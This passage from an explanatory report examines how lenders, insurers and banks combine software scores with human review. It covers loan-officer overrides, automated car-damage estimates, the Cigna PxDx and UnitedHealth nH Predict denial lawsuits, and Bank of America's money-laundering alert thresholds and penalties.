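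The researchers randomly chose about half of 428 lenders to receive a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their “expertise and private information”. The other lenders saw only the recommendation. The slider appeared at the end of November 2018, and the study ran until February 2019.

Lenders with the slider increased their average deviation from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They did not lend more in total, but they moved credit toward customers with weaker scores by making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Those customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than in the control group, although payments should have got worse if the model had been right about them.

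The whole improvement came from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues infer that the model had already captured the information in public sources, including sources that older credit models ignored. When little public information about a company exists, a supplier who has visited its warehouse may know more about it than the model captures.

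The slider was less helpful where several lenders competed for the same customer. In those cases, lenders who had it took on more credit risk than the control group but also gained more sales. That may be a sensible trade for a supplier, which profits from the goods as well as the credit, though a bank has no sale to offset the extra risk. The study is also short, and the control lenders were already using some judgment of their own, since lenders in the sample deviated from the recommended limits by 62% on average. The study therefore measures the value of some additional discretion, not how well the model would do alone.

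### Loan officers who overrule refusals

In Zhejiang, the loan officers had much more freedom. The software's report on each applicant recommended approval or denial and suggested a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and made the final decision. Chen and colleagues studied about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended denying 61% of them.

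The officers lent more than the software recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average against 127,000), charged less (14.5% against 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay. Chen and colleagues estimate that these changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers improved on the software's terms for 52% of loans, but they lost much more on their worst decisions than they gained on their best ones. Lending too much to someone who defaults can cost a large part of the principal, whereas lending more to a good customer earns only some extra interest.

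The averages vary with the officer's circumstances and what she wrote in the file. The table shows some of the results converted to percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Officer's contribution to profit, compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would support them | +0.9 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
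| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.4 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |

The positive rows concern facts that the software did not have or could not interpret. For example, one officer noted that an applicant with a pending court case was the plaintiff. The negative rows describe favouritism, pressure to approve, difficult files and tiredness. A lender learns nothing about a borrower from the time of day or the day of the week, so the rows involving these suggest that the same application could have received different treatment an hour earlier. They are correlations, though, and officers may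 have left their most troublesome cases until the end of the day.

In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving the default rate of their past loans the same weight as the number they approved. Afterwards, the officers' extra information added more value and shared origins no longer had a detectable effect. But complex cases and tiredness harmed their decisions more than before, perhaps because they were trying harder on each file. Officers with better incentives may therefore need more time per case.

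These figures do not show that the officers were wrong to overrule the refusals, because Chen and colleagues estimated the software's profit as if the company would have made even the loans the software recommended denying, on the software's terms. Following the software would have meant no loan and no interest. Their alternative calculation replaces the recommended rate on these loans with the average rate on other recent loans. It leads to similar conclusions about the conditions in the table, but still does not compare approving these borrowers with refusing them. Some would probably have turned down the software's higher rates, which makes its estimated profit too high. The study also leaves out everyone the officers refused, including any good applicants the software would have approved. It is better evidence about when officers add value than about whether the company needs them.

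Officers can also do harm by agreeing too readily. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment, found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice, as co-author Tian Lu discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This is compatible with the losses in Zhejiang, because an officer can question a recommendation and still follow it, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of judgement. A lender learns more by asking officers to record information they have that the software lacks, and then checking whether loans with such information recorded perform better.

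### Judging underwriters on the cases they receive

A lender can easily misjudge its underwriters by comparing default rates on the loans they approve with those on loans its software approves, because underwriters receive riskier applications. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented applications, 6.5% of the loans that underwriters approved defaulted, compared with 2% of those approved automatically. But of the 300 applicants referred to underwriters, 16% would have defaulted if all had been approved.

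Testing underwriters on a sample of all applications has the opposite effect and overstates their accuracy on referrals. They made the right decision in 248 of the 300 referrals, or 83%. If they had also reviewed the 600 applications that the software approved, and approved every one, their accuracy would have risen to 93% without any improvement in their judgement. The test would also distort the two rates that set the referral band. The share of good loans passed (t) would appear to rise from 85% to 96%, but the share of bad loans caught (s) would appear to fall from 69% to 55%, because the underwriters would also have missed the 12 defaults among the applications the software approved. Using the earlier costs, the lender would then set both thresholds too low, so it would refer some applicants it should approve and refuse some it should refer.

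Even 83% means little on its own, because a missed default costs this lender ten times as much as a lost customer. The underwriters are worth their salaries only if they do better on the same cases than software that approves applicants who score below the 9.1% threshold and refuses the rest.

To find out, a lender can let the software decide a random share of the cases that it would normally refer, and send the rest to underwriters as usual. It can then compare the profit per application in the two groups, after subtracting the cost of the reviews. A refused applicant earns the lender nothing in either group, so the lender doesn't need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. The loans have to run long enough for defaults to appear, and with these costs it would take more than a thousand referrals in each group to reliably detect a difference of $100 per application. The car lender's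 experiment also randomised applications, but across easy and hard cases alike, and the Zhejiang study covered only loans that officers had approved, so neither measured what underwriters add on the cases that a lender's own software refers.

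## Paying insurance claims automatically and sending the rest to adjusters

An insurer has to decide both whether a claim is valid and how much it is worth, whereas a lender mainly has to decide whether to approve an applicant, who usually says how much she wants. The insurer can therefore pay an honest customer within minutes but pay too little. A lender eventually learns from defaults which of its approvals were wrong, but an insurer may hear about a low payment only if the customer notices and objects.

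### From the first report to the payment

A claim begins with the first notice of loss, the customer's first report of what happened. When the driver in the earlier invented example scrapes his bumper on a gatepost, the insurer's app asks him when and where it happened, whether anyone was hurt and whether another car was involved. An injury or a dispute over fault is a good reason to send the claim to an adjuster before anyone looks at a photograph.

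The software then checks that the policy was in force that day and covers the car, the driver and this kind of damage. It also looks up the deductible, the part of the loss that the customer pays. Most of this involves comparing records. It becomes harder when the answer depends on the policy's wording, for example on whether a driver delivering a parcel for a friend was using the car for business.

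Next the customer uploads photographs and any documents, such as a garage's estimate. The software checks that the pictures are sharp and show the right car, estimates the cost of repair and calculates a fraud score. Pictures are becoming weaker evidence. Green (2026), in *Claims AI’s safest first win*, reports that the insurer Aviva has seen a growing number of claims supported by AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in car insurance. (The section on people who learn the approval limits returns to this.)

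The insurer automatically pays the estimate minus the deductible if the fraud score is low, no rule requires an adjuster and the estimate is under the payment limit. Otherwise it refers the claim to an adjuster. Because the limit applies to the software's estimate of the repair cost, an estimate that is too low can both underpay the claim and keep it from an adjuster who might have corrected it.

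Some people in the industry would rather automate only the steps before the payment decision. Rob Galbraith, a consultant whom Green interviewed, wants software to gather the evidence and leave the judgement to the adjuster, who may now spend much of her day collecting information from eight to 12 sources. This is a sensible way to start, but the person who makes the final decision may add little if she sees only what the software has selected. The dispute over Cigna's claim reviews, discussed below, is largely about this problem.

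The type of loss also affects how much software can safely do. The stolen parka in Lemonade's three-second record had a known price, so the insurer had little left to estimate once it had accepted the claim. Even if the company's figure were typical, it would be of little use for judging car claims, where the hard part is estimating the amount.

### Estimating a car's damage from photographs

An image model typically starts by outlining the parts of the car in each photograph, such as the bumper, hood and headlights. It then looks for scratches, dents and cracks, matches each one to a part and grades how bad it is. Several photographs may show the same dent, so the software has to avoid counting it twice.

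The grade helps determine whether the garage should repair the part or replace it. Suppose a dented bumper needs five hours of work at $60 an hour, or $300. A new one costs $350 plus two hours of fitting, or $470, and either needs painting afterwards. Repair is cheaper in this case, but if the dent is deeper than it looks and needs eight hours, repair costs $480 and replacement is cheaper. The software then adds up parts, labour and paint, using a price list and local labour rates. An estimate can be wrong even if the model has found every dent, because the hours or the prices may be wrong.

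Photographs also can't show damage behind the bumper. In *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model that could read images, a list of prices and a picture of a car with a badly damaged front end. The model classified the hood as probably beyond repair and the engine as something only a mechanic could assess. It estimated the loss at between $3,050 and $5,065 “or higher”, including an allowance for unseen damage. An insurer that automatically pays claims up to $4,000 would pay this one at the bottom of the range and refer it to an adjuster at the top.

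*Gemini vs GPT-4V* (2023) asked two models to assess a damaged car. One called the damage mostly cosmetic, with possible structural damage underneath, and estimated that the repair would cost at least several thousand dollars. The other called the damage severe and estimated the repair at more than $5,000, which it said was more than the car was worth. The researchers described both assessments as accurate, but an insurer would repair the car based on the first and scrap it based on the second.

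Both papers are early demonstrations on individual cars, and the researchers judged the answers themselves, so the papers illustrate the problem but don't measure how often such estimates are right. A proper test would compare the estimates with the final repair bills for a large random sample of claims. Comparing them with a human estimator's figures from the same photographs is cheaper, but it would count the software as correct when it missed the same damage as the human. The test should also report overestimates and underestimates separately, because they can cancel out in an average. If half the estimates are $300 too high and half are $300 too low, the average error is zero even though every customer receives the wrong amount.

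### Offers that are too low

When a garage takes off the bumper and finds a bent bracket or a broken sensor, it normally asks the insurer for more money. These requests, called supplements, are routine and correct many low estimates, but only for customers who take the car to a garage. Some customers keep the cash and drive with the dent, or sell the car. If accepting the first payment also means giving up any further claim, even a customer who discovers the damage later can't recover the difference.

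Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer automatically pays 1,000 claims at an average of $1,400 before deductibles, and every estimate is right about the visible damage. A quarter of the cars also have hidden damage that would cost another $900 to repair. Of those 250 owners, 150 submit a supplement and are paid in full. The other 100 are each $900 short, or $90,000 in total. The insurer sees supplements on only 15% of claims, although 25% of the cars had hidden damage. It learns the true cost only for customers who come back, which is a version of the selective-labels problem.

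Adding an allowance for hidden damage to every offer, as GPT-4V did, would not solve this. An allowance of $225 would be right on average, but the insurer would overpay 750 customers by $225 and initially underpay the other 250 by $675. Inspections would show which cars have hidden damage, but the insurer would have to pay for both the inspections and the damage they revealed. If it uses a formula that counts only its own money, like the lender's formula for the referral band, it has no reason to inspect.

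Customer satisfaction is a poor check on whether a payment was high enough, because a driver who rates the insurer on the day the money arrives has usually not yet seen a repair bill. Supplements, reopened claims, disputes and complaints are better checks, but they all depend on someone noticing that the payment was too low. Comparing supplement rates on automatic payments and adjusters' payments would also mislead, for the same reason that comparing default rates on loans approved by software and by underwriters would.

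The insurer can get a better answer by inspecting a random sample of the cars whose claims it paid automatically. In this example, about 230 inspections would be enough to estimate the average hidden damage to within about $50 per car. A random test like the one suggested for underwriters, comparing offers with the final repair cost, would show whether adjusters make more accurate offers.

### Cigna's bulk denials

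The main public disputes about automated claims concern US health insurers that allegedly let software refuse payment and had doctors approve the refusals in name only.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna has a list of tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. If the codes on a doctor's bill match the list, the software pays the claim. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to company documents that ProPublica reviewed, the medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to deny 50 claims.

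Cigna says the system covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's, because a system can pay nearly all claims automatically and still deny a very large number without proper review. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million.

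The origin of PxDx shows why the cost of review matters. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. If a review costs $300 and the bill is $350, then by the earlier formula, an insurer with a perfect reviewer should pay without review unless the chance that the claim is invalid exceeds 86%. Signing denials in batches makes each one cost almost nothing. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it had been paying every claim for the test. It estimated that adding the test would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

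The formula also includes m, the cost to the insurer of denying a valid claim. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose that every valid appeal succeeds and costs $300 to handle. For each valid $350 claim it denies, the insurer spends an average of $15 on appeals and keeps an average of $332.50 that it owed. This makes m negative, so the insurer profits from the mistake. Leaving aside lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, wrongful denials would not cost the insurer money until 54% of patients appealed. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described to ProPublica the same incentive to deny every claim and see which ones are appealed.

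Cigna disputes this account. It says the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the health plans, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says that a patient's doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the bill, which would fix some mistakes without an appeal. Because the review takes place after treatment, no one goes without care. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service, so in those cases the doctor bears the loss.

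Matching codes can lead an insurer to reject a justified claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden is a doctor, and few patients would be as well equipped to keep appealing.

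If a doctor signs every denial, referring a claim to that doctor is, in economic terms, an automatic refusal. In the earlier formula, such a reviewer catches all the invalid claims and passes none of the valid ones (s = 1 and t = 0). The expected cost of review is then c + (1 − p)m, which is the cost of automatic refusal plus the cost of the signature.

A federal judge has reached a similar view on legal grounds. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of this promise, under which an algorithm could decide “so long as a medical director pushes the button” (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true,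 and Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna calls that figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all.

The judge considered evidence on one question and ruled for Cigna, finding no genuine dispute that PxDx had never reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the first-named plaintiff. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for the unpaid benefits. Three plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to them under federal benefits law, and two of them can also sue under California's unfair competition law. The remaining dispute is mostly about who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs could win it without showing that each denied test was necessary.

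By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties had agreed to coordinate depositions with a similar case in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on October 30 the plaintiffs asked the California court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The request concerns who may take part in the case, and the court has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

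### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

PxDx concerns bills for care patients have already received, while the case against UnitedHealth concerns care they still needed, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a serious injury. A patient who loses coverage mid-stay has to pay for the rest or leave.

The plaintiffs are customers of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, or their estates. They allege that the company relied on a program called nH Predict instead of doctors. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. Gene Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that he broke his leg and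 ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

An estimate based on similar patients can be right on average but badly wrong for one person. Whether that error harms the patient depends on how freely staff can depart from the estimate. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projections, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average over many patients, they could still let one stay run long when another ended early.

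UnitedHealth rejects the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the company denies any use of nH Predict. The company also says medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

Journalists and social media users often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and we would know nothing about the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. People probably appeal when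 they have a strong case, so the rate among everyone else is likely below 90%, but some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. A reversal can also reflect new medical records instead of a mistake in the original decision.

High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage. The newsletter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won over 80% of the appeals. Nearly one denial in ten was therefore overturned. For nursing-facility stays, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests handled by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. These figures are a serious criticism of how insurers deny care, but the small gap between the last two rates is weak evidence that nH Predict made denials worse.

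In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. He allowed the other two, which alleged that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and had failed to deal with customers in good faith. The contracts stated that UnitedHealth's clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from the four-level appeals process they would normally have had to complete before suing. He did so partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process so that no court could review them. As in the Cigna case, the judge assumed that the allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

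In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) says the court refused requests for financial data about the purchase of naviHealth and for documents about employees' incentives to use the program, but the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered says UnitedHealth must disclose the savings behind the purchase. The newsletter also says that the case moved toward a decision on class certification over the summer of 2026, and that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly identical facts.

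## Scoring money-laundering alerts to decide which ones analysts see

Nobody appeals when a bank wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, as a patient can when an insurer wrongly denies a claim, so the bank's own tests are the main protection against a badly set threshold. Bank of America ran such tests for years without changing its threshold, and in October 2026 it agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion in penalties.

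### From a transaction to a report

Traditionally, a first-level analyst looks at every alert that the monitoring rules raise and either closes it or passes it to a second-level team. That team opens a case, which is a file of what the bank knows about the customer's unusual activity, then investigates and recommends whether to file a SAR.

A bank can use scores in two ways to decide which money-laundering alerts analysts see. It can score each alert separately and close or hibernate those with the lowest scores. Or it can give each alert points, add up the points for each customer and open a case only when the total reaches a threshold. The second method in effect hibernates a customer's alerts while her total is below the threshold, because only new activity can bring them to anyone's attention.

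Neither kind of score can bring an analyst a transaction that no rule has flagged.

### A model trained on analysts' decisions

Developers train an alert-scoring model on past alerts and analysts' decisions about them. The model estimates how likely an analyst is to find an alert suspicious, given details such as the amount, the rule that raised it and the customer's history. The bank then sets two thresholds. Software hibernates or closes alerts below the lower one, first-level analysts review those in the middle, and alerts above the upper one go directly to the second-level team.

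Because the model learns from analysts' decisions, it repeats their mistakes. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past alerts about cash deposits by car washes. Fifty involved money laundering, but the analysts recognised only 10 of them. The model therefore gives such alerts a score of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. If the bank closes every alert that scores below 2%, it will close all the car-wash alerts, including ones like the 10 that analysts caught. A test against the analysts' old decisions would count only those 10 as misses and the other 40 as correct closures.

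Retraining can make this worse. Closed alerts lead to no SARs, so if the bank records them all as harmless, the next model will put the risk from car washes close to zero. This is another version of the selective-labels problem. A lender at least learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid, but a bank that files a SAR often never learns whether the customer committed a crime. Even the bank's positive examples therefore record only what its staff suspected.

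Sending some randomly chosen low-scoring alerts to analysts helps break this cycle (see the section on estimating the errors among cases no one reviewed). But analysts with the same blind spot would close the same 40 car-wash alerts again. A bank would learn more by giving experienced investigators extra time to review the sample, and by checking how the model had scored customers who later became the subject of a subpoena.

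### Hibernation in practice

*Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning* (Halford, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes building such a model and using it on live alerts. The developers designed it as a "bolt-on" to an existing rule-based monitoring system, to imitate the analysts' review.

Before the change, analysts reviewed every alert. By the end of the study, the model was hibernating 19% of alerts and sending 18% directly to the second-level team, which left 63% for first-level analysts. The time taken to investigate and submit SARs fell by 61%.

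Most of that gain probably came from the highest-scoring alerts. Alerts that end in a SAR are more likely to have high scores, and the alerts that the model escalated no longer had to wait for a first-level analyst. Hibernating harmless alerts can speed up a SAR only by shortening the queue. A bank worried about missed cases could therefore start by escalating high-scoring alerts automatically and leaving the rest to its analysts. The drawback is that senior investigators will spend time on some harmless alerts that a first-level analyst would have closed in minutes.

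Halford and colleagues conclude that the model consistently identified low-risk alerts correctly. Since the model imitates analysts, agreement with them would not be enough to prove this. Before copying the design, a bank would most need to know how many of the hibernated alerts deserved a SAR. A bank with 100,000 alerts a year would set aside 19,000 if it hibernated 19%, and if only one in 200 of those were reportable, it would miss 95 reports a year.

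Hibernating an alert offers some protection that closing it outright doesn't, because a customer who keeps laundering money will probably trigger more alerts. It doesn't protect against someone who moves a large sum through the account once and never uses it again.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, used the points design. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) summarises the findings of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank's own system, Event Processor, gave each alert points and grouped the alerts by customer. It opened a case only if a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank chose this threshold by “stakeholder judgment” and kept it until December 2023.

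The number of points assigned to each alert mattered as much as the threshold for opening a case. Internal tests repeatedly showed that the system gave some high-risk factors only one point. A hypothetical customer who triggered a one-point alert every month would never have more than 13 points in any 13-month period, so she could trigger 120 alerts over ten years without anyone opening a case. If each alert were worth two points, the system would open a case at the tenth.

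A bank can also tighten or loosen such a system by changing the points instead of the threshold. In 2021, Bank of America recalibrated its points and reduced them overall. If a bank cuts all its points by a tenth, a group that used to score 22 scores 19.8 and no longer reaches the threshold of 20. An auditor who checked only the threshold would miss the change.

According to Legal 500, Bank of America presented the 2021 change as “case load reduction” with a “permissible” loss of suspicious activity reports. Accepting some loss is not unreasonable in itself, because any threshold above zero will miss something. But for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on how much it was willing to miss, and without one a bank can call almost any loss permissible after seeing the number.

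### Tests the bank didn't act on

Bank of America tested its 20-point threshold by having investigators review groups that had scored just below it, and they found that between 38% and 45% of these warranted a SAR. If a threshold is in the right place, cases just below it should rarely be worth reporting. At those rates, investigators would have found another reportable case for every two or three more they opened.

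In 2023, the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had revealed gaps in the controls. The second test concluded that the system was “working as intended”. Repeating a test is reasonable if the first one had a flaw, but the bank should identify the flaw before it sees the new result. A manager who repeats only the unfavourable tests will eventually get a favourable result by chance, even if the controls haven't improved.

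The bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, used the same system. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, the SEC found that Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. Its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to SARs. The yields of 38% to 45% in FinCEN's case are much stronger evidence that 20 was too high, because almost any threshold would exclude some groups that would have led to SARs.

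Compliance Week dates Merrill's missed reports from April 2020 to September 2024, so the failures continued for nine months after the threshold changed.

Bank of America could also have noticed the problem by looking at what prompted its investigations. For several years, more than a third of them began with law enforcement inquiries, subpoenas or other outside events. Every bank receives some cases this way, and a high share could simply mean that it receives many subpoenas. But when an outside inquiry leads to a SAR, the bank should check whether its own system had flagged the customer and how many points it had given her. This takes very little extra work, because the bank has to investigate those customers anyway.

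### Doubling the number of investigations

When Bank of America finally lowered the threshold, it expected investigations to double and estimated that it would need about 750 more staff. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, or roughly one per new employee each working day.

As a rough estimate of the bank's savings, 750 employees at an assumed $100,000 a year each would cost $75 million a year, or $450 million from the start of 2018 to the end of 2023. This is consistent with Legal 500's report that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Each investigation would cost about $390, so at a yield of 40%, the bank could have found each additional reportable case near the threshold for about $1,000.

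Under the formula for the referral band, if investigators catch every reportable case, a bank should investigate whenever the chance that a case is reportable exceeds the cost of an investigation divided by the cost of a miss. A bank that ignores groups with a 38% chance is acting as if a missed report cost it less than about $1,030.

After lowering the threshold, the bank re-examined past activity and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 suspicious activity reports (SARs) involving nearly $4 billion. The monitoring rules had already flagged the customers in these reports, but the scoring system had not opened cases on them.

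More cases are of little use without people to investigate them. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report that in 2024 the bank had 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator. If each alert needed its own investigation, 750 people working at the projected rate would take just over a year to clear them, with no time for new ones. The real task was probably smaller, because one case can cover many alerts. (The section on staffing the review queue covers another large backlog, at the payments company Block.)

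A lower threshold also could not fix cases where the system raised too few alerts to score. According to Legal 500, Event Processor had only limited coverage of deposits of negotiable instruments, such as money orders, and tens of billions of dollars in such deposits by high-risk customers went effectively unmonitored.

Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction customers received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. The money orders in a group often had consecutive numbers and round amounts, and together came to just under $3,000, the threshold for identification requirements. This pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illicit money and export them.

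Compliance staff did notice at least one of these customers. In 2022, they recommended closing its accounts, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the customer's money came from. The team responsible for the relationship objected that the customer was “a large and valued client”, and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Opening more cases would have made little difference if the bank was unwilling to act on those it already had.

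### What the regulators found and what the bank admitted

FinCEN assessed a penalty of $1.2 billion. It gave the bank credit for a $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, so adding the two penalties would count the $750 million twice. The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

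News reports differ on whether Bank of America admitted anything, partly because they concern different orders. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) describes an order in which the bank neither admits nor denies the charges and pays no penalty. But in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank “admits to the Statement of Facts and Violations”. According to Legal 500, the admission covers wilful violations from January 2018 to July 2025. The bank has therefore admitted the facts about the 20-point threshold in FinCEN's order, whereas most of the claims in the Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits are only allegations.

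In its 2024 order, the OCC had already described a “systemic failure” to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into cases, and a shortage of people to investigate them. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the regulator later found that the bank had completed few of the significant steps it needed to take, that its audit function had overlooked long-standing problems, and that the head of Bank Secrecy Act compliance and their staff lacked the necessary skills.

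Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* quotes the bank as saying that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, dedicated thousands of employees to fighting financial crime and made substantial progress on the required work. The day after the penalty, Azhar, Basil and Schroeder (2026) reported that the bank had also reshuffled staff to address the regulators' concerns, in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*. Neither the spending nor the number of employees shows how many reportable cases the bank still misses.

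Crowley and Priamursky, citing the OCC's 2026 order, write that from 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity that the system captured never reached an investigation. Read literally, this is a share of all the captured suspicious activity, including what investigators saw, but it resembles the yields from FinCEN's case, which are shares of the groups just below the threshold. If the OCC's figure is also a yield from testing, it does not measure how much of the total the bank missed.

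The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a bank investigates 1,000 reportable groups and leaves 500 other groups alone, of which 200 are reportable. Of the groups it left alone, 40% are reportable, but the bank has missed 200 of 1,200 reportable groups, or 17%. Crowley and Priamursky's wording fits the literal reading better, but they do not explain how the OCC calculated the range. The figure is good evidence that the bank missed a lot of suspicious activity, but it shouldn't be used as a miss rate to compare Bank of America with other banks.

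### Reusing an analyst's clearance

Sanctions screening is separate from money-laundering monitoring and usually happens before a payment goes through. Software compares the names in the payment with lists of people and companies that the bank must not deal with, and holds the payment if it finds a match. Many matches are coincidental, so an analyst compares other details and releases the payment if it involves someone else.

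According to Crowley and Priamursky, Bank of America's system automatically released later payments if their alerts matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared. This saved analysts from repeatedly checking the same coincidental match when, for example, a customer paid a harmless supplier every week.

But reusing a clearance removes the chance for a second analyst to catch the first one's mistake. Suppose that analysts wrongly clear 5% of genuine matches, and that a customer tries to send 50 payments to a sanctioned company. If a different analyst judges each payment independently and the bank blocks the company once anyone recognises it, an average of about 0.05 payments will get through. If the system reuses the first clearance, there is a 5% chance that all 50 will get through, so the average is 2.5, almost 50 times as many.

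A correct clearance can also become dangerous if the system applies it too widely. For example, an analyst might clear a payment to a company called Orion Shipping because its address differs from that of a sanctioned company with the same name. If the software stores only the name, it will later release a payment to the sanctioned company. A safer design would reuse the clearance only if the account number and address also match, and would cancel it when the sanctions list or the recipient's details change. The bank should also have someone recheck a sample of the clearances its software reuses most.

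OFAC found 475 apparent sanctions violations at Bank of America. Legal 500 attributes them to problems including poorly calibrated alerts and slow updates to the lists, so reused clearances do not account for all of them.

The bank's money-laundering alert system had another exception that removed human judgement. It gave certain customers zero points for risk factors related to cash machines and to structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Crowley and Priamursky describe these customers as "exempt", presumably from reports on large cash transactions. Such an exemption is a reason to expect large cash deposits, but not to ignore signs that the customer is disguising them.

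### When closing alerts makes sense

Closing some alerts automatically may help a bank catch more crime, because its analysts can review the rest more carefully. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 300 are reportable. If its analysts rush through all of them, they catch 80% of the reportable ones, or 240. If software closes the 2,000 lowest-scoring alerts, including five reportable ones, the analysts have more time and catch 90% of the remaining 295, or about 265.

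In this example, automatic closure catches more crime as long as fewer than about 33 of the 2,000 closed alerts (1.7%) are reportable. If the bank closed alerts at random, about 60 of them would be reportable, and it would catch more crime by letting analysts rush. The benefit therefore depends on how well the score identifies harmless alerts. It also depends on the bank keeping the analysts who would have reviewed the low-scoring alerts. If it cuts their jobs instead, it saves money but catches fewer criminals than before.

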